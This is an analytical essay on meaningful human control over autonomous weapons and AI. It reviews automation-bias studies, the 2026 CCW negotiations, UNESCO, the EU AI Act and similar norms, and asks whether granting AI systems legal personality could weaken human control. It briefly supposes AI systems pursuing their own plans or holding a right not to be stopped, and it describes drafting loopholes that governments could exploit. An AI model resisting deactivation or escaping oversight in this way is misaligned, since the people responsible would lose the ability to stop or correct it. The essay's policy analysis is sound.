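Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that keeping a human "in the loop", so that the system cannot act without a person's input, is not enough for human control, though people often describe control this way. The person may influence only the less important parts of the process, may lack information or alternatives, or may misjudge what the system can do. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) likewise treats control as a property of the whole arrangement of people and machines, from design and training to deployment and review. A person can also be in control without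 being in the loop at the last moment. For example, a sailor cannot steer a homing missile after firing it, but the missile pursues the particular warship that the sailor chose.

Human oversight begins only once a system is running, while control also covers earlier decisions about what to build, whether to use it and what to use it against. A sailor who fires a missile controls it without overseeing its flight. An employee appointed to supervise four hundred AI-managed companies formally has oversight of them all but probably doesn't control most of them.

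Accepting responsibility after the event is also different from having control. A government that compensates the family of a civilian killed by a faulty weapon accepts responsibility, but the payment does not show that anyone could have prevented the death. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some civil liability requires only a simple causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The law can therefore make people pay for things they did not control. Tracing requires more than a person to blame, because its purpose is to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent the harm.

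### An operator who approves every target in seconds

Some reports said that operators spent only a few seconds approving each target proposed by Lavender, an AI system that Israel used in Gaza. The study *Black Box Warfare* (2026), quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's (2026) blog post *AI for Military Support*, mentions reports of approvals in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the initial reporting was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted. Short deadlines are not limited to Gaza. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to act on AI recommendations that he or she cannot fully audit.

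Whether quick approval is meaningful depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to defer to machine output. Kahn and colleagues tested for it in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets used the wings and tail of pictured aircraft to judge whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each cadet played ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft obscured. In most rounds, the cadet gave an answer, received advice and could then change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as well tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

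The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Across all rounds, cadets changed their answers about as often for an AI as for a human, but nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% compared with 4.6%). They seem to have responded more to evidence of reliability than to whether the adviser was a machine.

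The experiment's design made bad advice easier to resist than it would be for an operator. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator reviewing a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first. The participants were also volunteers in a survey, not officers in combat, and the two groups took part three years apart. The experiment shows that trained people can resist bad advice when they have already formed their own view, which is a reason to design targeting systems that make operators form one first.

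The newer *Black Box Warfare*, published online in July 2026, suggests something similar. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system and found that they tended to distrust the AI, especially when a strike threatened heavy civilian harm. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, which Shereshevsky ran with two colleagues. He reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human officers than from the AI, but that this difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

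Evidence of automation bias in civilian work is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not, with weaker effects where experts did their usual work. But experts can still be misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. They had first seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which had led them to trust the system.

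An operator can also fail without any bias, because there are too many targets. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds a hundred targets a year and an AI system that generates fifty a day. At that rate, even a sceptical operator may have no time to act on their doubts.

If the operator would have approved a strike on a civilian as readily as one on a combatant, the operator's reasons have no influence on who dies, and the approval adds nothing to tracking, the system's responsiveness to human reasons. The system may still track the reasons of the commanders who decided how much certainty to require, in which case control lies with them. Such an operator also fails to guard against the machine's mistakes. The named person who approved each strike is accountable on paper, but took part in the decision without really making it and may have known too little to be fairly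 blamed.

### A munition that searches an area for hours

Some munitions can circle over an area for hours, looking for enemy radars, and attack one without any further human decision. Suppose an officer launches such a munition at noon, and at three o'clock the enemy parks a mobile radar next to a hospital. The officer now has a strong reason not to attack. The munition fails the tracking condition because it detects radar signals but not hospitals, so it would attack anyway.

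A munition that lacks meaningful human control elsewhere might have it over an empty stretch of sea. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can keep a limited machine under control by limiting where it operates, as a city might by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. They reject the view that a human must always decide on each attack shortly before it happens. But they doubt that existing military procedures are enough, because a commander may follow every step without understanding what the weapon will do.

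Amoroso and Tamburrini are stricter. The munition operates at level 5, which they rule out, and they treat its ability to loiter over an area as a reason for more human control. Article 36's requirement also counts against the munition if its possible targets need separate consideration. The disagreement is about whether a decision at launch can cover a target nobody has seen yet. It plausibly can when the search is short and the area contains only warships. Over a town, the officer would have to predict hours of other people's movements, which few officers could honestly claim to do.

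### A commander who cannot recall the weapon

Suppose a commander knows exactly what a weapon can do and accepts that others will hold her responsible for its effects. She launches it and has no radio link to call it back.

The commander satisfies the tracing condition completely. Whether the tracking condition is met depends on what might change before the weapon strikes. She cannot recall the weapon after launch. A gunner cannot recall an artillery shell either, but it lands so soon that the gunner's reasons seldom change in flight. If the weapon searches for six hours and the two sides agree to a ceasefire after two, the commander has a decisive reason to stop the attack but no way to make the weapon respond to it. The weapon's sensors would not help, because they cannot detect a ceasefire from the air.

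The commander can no longer guard against failure after the launch, but she is still accountable, much like the driver who chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who says a general must consider, among other things, whether a weapon can be deactivated immediately before using it. A commander who ignores this may be fully responsible for an attack that she could not stop. Keeping a human responsible is therefore not enough to keep a human in control. Conversely, if an AI became a legal person and took over someone's responsibility, that would not by itself prove that people had lost the power to stop it.

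### Where the machine's legal status enters

None of these cases depended on whether the law treats the machine as a person or an object. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not discuss the legal status of machines, so any link between that status and their conditions is an inference.

Legal status is not part of the tracking condition. Making the circling munition a legal person in mid-flight would not change its sensors, its software, or its response to a radar beside a hospital. Legal personality would not help the munition meet the condition either, because only human reasons count. An AI system that pursued its own plans would not be under human control just because the law treated those plans as a person's.

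Guarding against failure requires information, time and a working means of intervention, and these do not depend on the AI's legal status either. A stop button works whether the law treats the AI as a person or an object, unless the law also forbids people to press it, which would mean granting the AI further rights.

Legal personality could affect tracing more, because whether a person who understands a system also expects to answer for it depends partly on the law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that being in control depends in part on a person's position within a "social or legal architecture of duties and responsibilities". Legal personality for AI would change that architecture. If a statute made an AI system liable for its own mistakes, its developers might come to see those mistakes as the system's responsibility, much as the programmers in the earlier example left responsibility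 to the commanders. This is not inevitable, because people can feel morally responsible for harm they need not pay for, and a statute can keep developers liable. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that commanders may not feel responsible even when the law clearly makes them so.

Legal personality could similarly undermine human control's role in ensuring that someone is accountable. An AI system could then appear in court as a defendant, and a government might consider the accountability requirement met. That would not satisfy Amoroso and Tamburrini's account, which concerns the criminal responsibility of individual humans. Tracing also requires at least one human, so an AI legal person could never meet that requirement. A state that named an AI as the accountable party would openly fail both accounts. The danger is harder to see if a human remains accountable on paper but no longer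 expects to answer for anything. Whether responsibility would actually shift depends on the statute and the branch of law.

Moral agency is separate from legal status. A Scottish partnership is a legal person, but nobody thinks this gives it a conscience. A legislature that recognised AI systems as legal persons to make them easier to sue would not be claiming that they can weigh a human life. An argument that a very advanced system is a moral agent, and may therefore decide to use force, would rest on the system's characteristics, so legal personality would not make it stronger or weaker. Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject that argument anyway, since they exclude artificial agents outright.

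Legal status could still affect every condition indirectly, because an owner who is no longer legally liable might spend less on sensors, training and the radio link. That is a prediction about how owners behave, and it does not follow from the meaning of control.

### Whether "meaningful" is too vague to undermine

A sceptic might object that "meaningful" is too vague for this analysis. If nobody knows what the word requires, no law on AI personality can be shown to conflict with it. There is good evidence of this vagueness. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed in 2014 that people had begun to drop "over individual attacks" from the phrase "meaningful human control", which could then refer to control over an attack, a weapon system or only some of its functions. Amoroso and Tamburrini think the ambiguity even helped the phrase succeed, because governments with different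 positions could all use it. The philosophical accounts also leave room for dispute, since two people can accept the tracking condition and disagree about which reasons are relevant. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* discusses an argument that a system must respond to the reasons its users ought to have, not only to those that actually motivate them.

A vague standard can still have clear cases. Courts apply the duty to take reasonable care without an exact definition, and no court would find that a surgeon who operated drunk had met it. Similarly, an operator who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them to clearly lacks meaningful control. That operator fails Article 36's test, contributes nothing to tracking and does none of Amoroso and Tamburrini's three jobs properly.

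Researchers have also begun to measure control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) uses both records of how drivers interact with partly automated cars and questionnaires about how much control they felt they had. The military experiments measure only whether people reject bad advice, but a regulator could set a threshold for that too. Negotiators can reduce the vagueness further by tying levels of control to particular weapons and settings, as Amoroso and Tamburrini propose.

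The objection does succeed against the charge that a statute granting AI personality would contradict the requirement of meaningful human control, since a statute can hardly contradict a requirement whose content is unsettled, except in clear cases. But vagueness makes it easier to make the requirement ineffective, because a government can keep endorsing meaningful human control while accepting weaker and weaker forms of control as meaningful. If AI personality weakened people's sense of responsibility, other states could point to little in a vague norm when they objected.

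## Human control and responsibility in the autonomous weapons negotiations

States in the CCW negotiations are trying to define the requirement of human control more precisely. In September 2026 their experts agreed on a nonbinding list of elements that a future instrument on autonomous weapons could contain. Drafts of the list reserve some tasks for a "human" but elsewhere refer to "individuals", "persons" or "those responsible". A legislature can make an AI system a legal person but not a human being, so the effect of AI personality depends partly on which word the negotiators choose.

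### The CCW and its consensus rule

The CCW dates from 1980. States add a separate protocol for each type of weapon they agree to ban or restrict, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. A 1995 protocol bans blinding laser weapons. By May 2026, 111 of the CCW's 128 parties had joined it, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

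The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, calls this a de facto veto and points out that the CCW has not produced a protocol since 2003. A state that had recognised AI systems as legal persons could therefore block a clause barring them from military command, just as any other state could block a clause allowing them to hold it.

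The CCW parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a group of governmental experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a first rolling text in 2024. He later told the parties that the group had met formally for 30 days over three years, according to the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

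### The 2019 guiding principles

The group's first major result was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the CCW parties endorsed in November 2019. The principles are soft law. Under one, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under another, states should not anthropomorphise these technologies when drafting policy on them.

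The word "cannot" in the accountability principle may describe current law, under which a machine has no duties and so cannot answer for anything. A state could then change that law by making machines legal persons. The word may instead express a rule that states must not shift accountability to machines, whatever their legal status. The rest of the sentence favours this second reading, because it requires humans to keep their responsibility. A state that recognised AI systems as persons but left every officer as liable as before would comply on either reading. It would breach the requirement that humans stay responsible if it let an AI system answer in a commander's place.

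A legislature can make robots legal persons, as it does companies, without treating them as human, so the principle against anthropomorphising has less to do with legal personality than it seems to. The principle would count against a status modelled on that of natural persons if a state justified it by how humanlike its weapons were, but no state has proposed that.

### What is binding and what is a draft

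International humanitarian law, including its rules on protecting civilians, already binds states that use autonomous weapons. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the states that belong to that protocol must also review the legality of new weapons, as Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, reminded the experts. (The NGO Article 36 took its name from this rule.)

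No treaty in force explicitly requires human control over autonomous weapons. Many governments infer the requirement from existing rules but disagree about how much control it demands. Russia told the other CCW parties in September that human control is important for complying with humanitarian law, but that each state should decide on its forms and methods. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

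The rest is soft law or drafts. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five successive versions of the text since late 2025: rolling texts of 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, a draft report of 7 July, a revised draft of 3 September and the final report. The group officially adopted the final report on 4 September. Human Rights Watch notes in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) that the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day, after the chair proposed to "stop the clock".

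The review conference endorsed the elements in November, which gives them political weight but does not make them law. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate had earlier told the experts that Türkiye would join the consensus only on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations and that every "must" in them reflects a duty the state concerned already has.

No treaty on autonomous weapons exists, so a state that recognised AI systems as legal persons today would not breach one. It could breach humanitarian law through what its forces did with AI systems, whether or not it recognised the systems as persons.

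### Clauses that require a human

The most detailed public draft on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) is the 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". If an AI system with legal personality approved each target, no human operator would have intervened, so the weapon would still count as autonomous and the rest of the text would apply to it.

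The result might differ under American policy. Sari (2026) quotes the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which defines an operator as "[a] person who operates a platform or weapon system", and takes "person" to mean a human being. The department surely meant that too. But if American law came to treat AI systems as persons, a contractor could argue that a weapon under an AI operator was not autonomous. That argument would be weak because the directive also requires human judgement over the use of force. The department could also rule it out by changing one word of the definition.

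The clause on legal assessment is firmer. The December text advises states to operate autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command and control, which includes "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Headquarters staff could ask an AI system whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm, but a human would still have to make an assessment, even if a statute made the system a legal person. But the clause does not specify how thorough the assessment must be, so an officer who endorses the system's opinion within seconds might formally comply, whether the system is legally a person or an object.

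Another clause in the December draft says states should ensure that the system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters "without human intervention", including through machine learning during the mission. A patrol drone could not, for instance, extend its own search area from a military airfield to the neighbouring town. Giving the drone legal personality would not change this, because its decision would still not be a human's. But the clause covers only changes that the weapon makes to itself, so it would not apply if an AI-managed company operated the drone and the company's AI manager sent the new search area. The July draft seems to have been stricter. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes it as containing assurances that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, which would also rule out changes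 by the AI manager.

The December text also obliges states to ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in March, added that such chains "will and must always be human". The clause leaves some doubt about whether every link in the chain must be human. An AI system might receive a general's order to defend a bridge, decide which units should do so and instruct them. It could hold that position if the clause requires humans only at the top and bottom of the chain, but not if every link must be human. Under either reading, changing the system's legal status would make no difference, because the clause requires humans and a legal person need not be human.

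### Clauses on individuals, persons and those responsible

Other clauses in the December text do not use the word "human". The experts wrote that humanitarian law imposes obligations on "States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines". No national statute could make this sentence false, because it describes international law and because a robot that Delaware or Argentina recognised as a person would still be a machine.

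"Individuals" almost certainly means human beings here. That is the word's usual sense in international law, and Delaware's draft bill also uses it that way when it contrasts individuals with entities. A company is neither an individual nor a machine, and it would rarely be a party to an armed conflict. An AI-managed company that flew drones for an army would therefore fall outside both halves of the sentence, but the state and the soldiers who used its services would not.

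The clause on responsibility, which builds on the 2019 principle, provides that states, parties to armed conflict and individuals "remain at all times responsible and accountable" for their decisions about autonomous weapons, "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The words "remain at all times" keep an army's officers responsible for their decisions even if others are responsible too. They would therefore defeat an argument that the army had transferred responsibility to the drone company, which is not a machine. They would not prevent a state from making the company liable as well.

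A more serious limit is that people remain responsible only for "their decisions". The officers decided to hire the company and chose where to send its drones. But if only the AI manager decided to attack a particular lorry, the officers could say that this decision was not theirs. This responsibility gap exists even if the law treats the AI system as an object. Legal personality could make it easier for a government to leave the gap open, because the AI system would be a defendant that appears to fill it.

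Some participants in the talks see human control as the remedy for unclear responsibility. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegate argued that states need the concept of human control to determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon is involved in a war crime. Stop Killer Robots likewise holds that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Critics of AI personality usually make the reverse argument, that people supervise a system because they will have to answer for it. Both can be true, but the first argument shows only that responsibility is hard to assign once human control is lost, not that moving responsibility to an AI system would end human control.

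Recognizing AI systems as legal persons would add to states' duties under one clause, which requires states to take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations of international law "by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction". The law often uses "persons" for companies as well as human beings. If an AI system were a person too, its home state would arguably have to police the system itself, even when it operated abroad. But the same text places no obligations under humanitarian law on machines, so it is unclear whether the system could violate that law. Negotiators could avoid this problem by writing "natural and juridical persons" and saying separately what they expect states to do about AI systems.

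The clause most open to misuse says states should ensure that "those responsible for their use" can adequately anticipate and control what the weapons do. If a statute made an AI system responsible for using a weapon, a government could claim that the system's own predictions were enough to satisfy the clause. A good answer is that the clause belongs to a list of measures for ensuring "context-appropriate human judgement and control", so "those responsible" must mean humans. But this answer depends on the list's heading, which the negotiators appear to have changed in 2026.

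### Clauses on the weapon and its mission

Several measures in the December text concern the weapon rather than the people around it. Under these measures, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out on its own. They should also keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects. These limits would apply in the same way to a weapon with legal personality.

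The experts dropped the restriction to military objects before July. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked them to restore a version of it that would limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A civilian bus, by contrast, becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may have returned to its normal route by the time an autonomous weapon strikes it. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the draft did not contain.

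Under another measure, states should ensure that a weapon "can be deactivated in a timely manner", or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, or both. The clause does not specify who should be able to deactivate it. A weapon that shuts itself down after an hour would comply even if nobody could stop it during that hour.

A right to keep running would conflict with this clause, but legal personality alone would not. The final report is looser and calls for deactivation or neutralisation where feasible, according to 日本時事新聞. A government might then claim that its own statute granting such a right had made deactivation unfeasible. Other states would have good reason to reject the claim, since the government had created the obstacle and could remove it.

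### What changed during 2026

The most important change for AI personality is in the word order of one phrase. The December text called for "human judgement and control". By September, the chair had suggested revisions, and Human Rights Watch urged the experts to keep "human" linked to both "judgment" and "control". Three days later, Türkiye's delegate referred to mentions of "control and human judgment" throughout the text, and the chair used the same phrase when he presented the adopted report. Both quotations come from automatic transcripts, which contain errors, but the same error is unlikely to appear in both.

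In the new word order, "human" describes only the judgement, so a government could argue that an AI system may exercise the control as long as a human contributes judgement at some point, perhaps when approving the mission. This reading is strained, since Human Rights Watch understands the final report as affirming that both human control and human judgement are necessary, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the weapons are to operate under responsible human command and control. But the December wording would have given no basis for the argument, and the argument makes it harder to answer a government that reads "those responsible" as including an AI system.

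The definition of an autonomous weapon also changed, and the final version excludes cases where the people who plan or carry out an attack choose the specific target and the time. The chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one chosen by "the personnel planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack", such as a particular formation of vehicles. A weapon still counts as autonomous if the personnel choose only a category, such as enemy tanks, and the weapon picks the individual tanks.

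"Personnel" normally means human staff. If the term included AI systems, a weapon whose targets an AI system had chosen could fall outside the definition, and none of the elements would apply to it. Legal personality alone would not make an AI system personnel. A company that supplies an army with fuel is a legal person, but it is not part of the army's personnel. A state would have to appoint an AI system to its staff and persuade others to accept the appointment. The negotiators could rule this out by writing "human personnel".

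Other changes removed safeguards. The July draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which the December text had not. The Red Cross wanted to keep this requirement. The transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that the chair tried to save it on 3 September by explaining more precisely what each term required. Human Rights Watch says the final report no longer contains these terms, and blames Russia, the United States and other states for weakening widely supported provisions. Investigators who cannot trace why a weapon struck a bus will find it harder to identify the officer or engineer at fault, and a government may then be more inclined to let an AI legal person answer for the attack.

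Human Rights Watch also reports that the final text leaves out design and development, leaves out ethical considerations, and covers only humanitarian law instead of international law as a whole. Without ethical considerations, the text gives little support to the objection that leaving life-and-death decisions to a machine violates human dignity, because that objection does not depend on whether the machine obeys the laws of war.

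On the same day, the chair deleted a paragraph under which states were to refrain from making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Some delegations had objected that "shall" was treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted the draft as a basis for further work. Switzerland called the draft a minimum and warned against more cuts.

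According to 日本時事新聞, the final report keeps the sentence that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. That sentence has remained from 2019 to 2026 under a rule that lets any state block it, and even governments that oppose a treaty accept the idea. In its 2024 submission to the UN, Japan said that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones, but also that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines.

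### The Seventh Review Conference

When the parties met in Geneva in November, they had to decide what the expert group should do next. The main proposals differed on whether it should write a protocol:

| Proposal | Intended result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
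| Elmer Schialer of Peru, chair of the responsible committee | Protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

In its paper, the United States argued that states could update a non-binding document more easily as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia likewise maintained that humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and it raised procedural objections, Jurist reports. The seven states anticipated calls for more discussion and wrote that negotiators should settle the remaining issues while drafting a protocol.

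Most governments sided with the seven. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states had expressed support for negotiating binding rules by early September, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the convention's members. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The General Assembly can decide by majority, but it cannot oblige the CCW's parties to negotiate.

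Under the adopted decision, which does not contain the word "negotiate", the experts are to write an instrument "without prejudging its nature" that sets out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should put it into practice. They must also consider whether that law needs further development, and recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. This mandate goes further than the 2023 one, which covered only elements of an instrument. But the group must again work by consensus, so the states that blocked a treaty mandate in November can also block a recommendation for a treaty in 2028. The group's next session begins on 1 March 2027.

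The conference was so divided that it failed to adopt even its agenda and rules of procedure. Switzerland, which presided over it, still called the outcome a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for a treaty. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or have effects their users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Red Cross had complained in a paper for the conference that the experts mostly confirmed general principles of humanitarian law without agreeing on what to prohibit.

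The two years of drafting give states a chance to close gaps that could be exploited if AI systems gained legal personality. They could restore "human" before "control", and write "the humans responsible" where the December text had "those responsible". Neither change would require them to agree on whether any country should recognise AI systems as persons. Türkiye and Russia could accept both without conceding that the text creates new obligations, though they might still object to a more exact requirement of human control.

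Even a well-worded protocol would bind only the states that joined it. The United States, where Delaware is considering allowing companies to have AI managers, has argued for a non-binding document and might well stay out. States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. That treaty could require human control without Russian or American consent, but neither country would have to comply.

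## Civilian AI norms, and what follows when one state departs from them

The drafts on autonomous weapons keep responsibility away from machines without mentioning legal personality. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence*, a civilian text that the agency's member states adopted in November 2021, advises governments that "AI systems should not be given legal personality themselves".

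### Why UNESCO needed two clauses

The advice is in paragraph 68, which addresses governments writing rules on AI. The same sentence begins with another principle, that "ultimate responsibility and accountability must always lie with natural or legal persons". "Legal persons" here means juridical persons, such as companies.

The principle on responsibility would not be enough by itself. Suppose a country made hospital triage systems legal persons, and one of them sent home a patient who was having a heart attack and later died. The government could comply with the first clause word for word by naming the system as the legal person responsible, even though no human or company answered for the death. The second clause prevents this by barring AI systems from being held responsible.

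A legislature can make software a legal person but not a natural one. A norm that requires a natural person therefore keeps its meaning regardless of national law. If a norm accepts any legal person, it also needs a rule about who may become one.

Other paragraphs of the Recommendation give only partial support. Paragraph 36 is firm that an AI system can never replace "ultimate human responsibility and accountability". Paragraph 42 is weaker because it assigns liability to "AI actors". That term covers natural and legal persons involved in any stage of a system's life, so it would include an AI legal person that tested other AI systems. Paragraph 35 asks states to ensure that responsibility can be attributed to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". The word "existing" might exclude types of legal entity introduced after 2021, or it might only mean that a victim must have someone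 real to sue.

An AI-managed company complies with both clauses of paragraph 68, because the legal person is the company, not the AI that runs it. Such a company fits less well with the rest of the Recommendation. UNESCO wants humans to make the final decision where the effects are hard to reverse. It also wants people to be able to contest decisions that affect their rights before a "designated staff member" who can correct them. A company without staff has nobody to designate. But UNESCO also encourages governments to test new rules in regulatory sandboxes, which Delaware could cite in favour of its trial.

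### How the wording changed

An expert group wrote the first version in the spring of 2020. *Legal personality & AI systems*, an online forum post, quotes what appears to be its text, which was blunter than the final one. Under that text, "responsibility should not be delegated to an AI system" and no AI system should receive legal personality. The post objects that this would also rule out a legal entity run entirely by an autonomous system, and asks what a company is "if not some sort of artificial agent".

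UNESCO then consulted the public and received more than 50,000 comments. UNESCO's *First draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2020) dropped the passage's ban on delegating responsibility, put "ultimate" before "responsibility", and added "themselves" to the clause on personality. All three changes leave more room for AI-managed companies. With "ultimate", an intermediate body such as a compensation fund can pay first, as long as a person remains ultimately responsible. With "themselves", the clause more clearly concerns the AI system and not a company that uses one. It is unknown whether the experts were responding to objections like the one in the forum post.

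Governments softened other parts of the text during the negotiations that followed. Under UNESCO's *Draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2021), member states were to apply it "on a voluntary basis", a phrase missing from the 2020 draft, and to introduce liability rules only "where necessary". The negotiators also replaced the "behaviour" of AI systems with their "functioning", which sounds less like a description of an agent. The draft became stricter in one respect, adding that, as a rule, people should not cede life and death decisions to AI systems. The wording of the clause on personality did not change, and the final text repeats it.

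The clause's survival is weaker evidence of governments' commitment than it seems. They accepted it after the European Parliament had dropped the idea of electronic persons and the whole text had become voluntary, so they gave up nothing by rejecting AI personality in 2021. Following the clause would require Argentina's government to give up part of a company-law reform if the clause covered automated companies, but its wording probably does not cover them.

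### The EU AI Act: human overseers, but not necessarily human defendants

The EU's AI Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is binding law. Its main duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. The current text of its human oversight rule, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that "natural persons" can effectively oversee them during use. Those people must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it in a safe state, and remain aware of automation bias.

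The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system under its own authority, to assign oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two natural persons must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities.

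Deployers need not be human. *Article 3* defines both providers and deployers as "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body". If a member state made an AI system a legal person, that system could presumably become the deployer of another one. It could then owe a deployer's duties and pay the fines, but it would still have to find humans to oversee the other system.

Recognition would thus leave the Act's rule on oversight intact but could leave no human answerable under its rules on responsibility. A company can already be the only party that pays a fine under the Act, but an ordinary company's directors may lose their jobs over it. An AI-managed company may have nobody in that position. If people supervise machines partly because they will have to answer for them, the overseers the Act requires would have less reason to do the work well.

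The Act also leaves gaps unrelated to legal personality. It does not limit how many systems one person may oversee, although someone responsible for hundreds could hardly oversee them "effectively". Running a company is not a high-risk use, so an AI manager needs human overseers only if it does something else on the Act's high-risk list. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

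### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the first day. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council members, to enter into force. A state that has only signed the treaty must avoid acts that would defeat its purpose, but need not yet carry out its provisions.

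The Convention's wording is much more open than the AI Act's. Article 8 requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" but does not require the overseer to be human. Article 9 requires states to ensure accountability and responsibility for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, without specifying who must be accountable. The obligations apply most directly to public authorities and to private parties acting for them. For other private parties, states may choose different measures that serve the same purpose. The Convention does not cover national defence.

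These norms do not forbid AI personality. A state could make an AI system a legal person and argue that providing a defendant satisfies Article 9. That argument would fail if the defendant had no money and the statute shielded everyone else, because the treaty also requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations. A well-funded AI legal person would be harder to object to. The dispute would then be about whether accountability in a human rights treaty means compensating victims or requiring somebody to explain and justify what happened, and the treaty does not settle this.

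### The British proposal

On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails he wants other governments to accept. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must be able to trust that AI is a force for good. Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20.

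Burnham's immediate concern is AI that improves itself without human direction, and the announcement does not mention legal personality. But the announcement's first guardrail would conflict with any statute that gave an AI system a right not to be stopped. It would not obviously conflict with Delaware's draft, which lets an owner and an official end the company. It might conflict, however, if "we can tell when it is going wrong" requires somebody to be watching.

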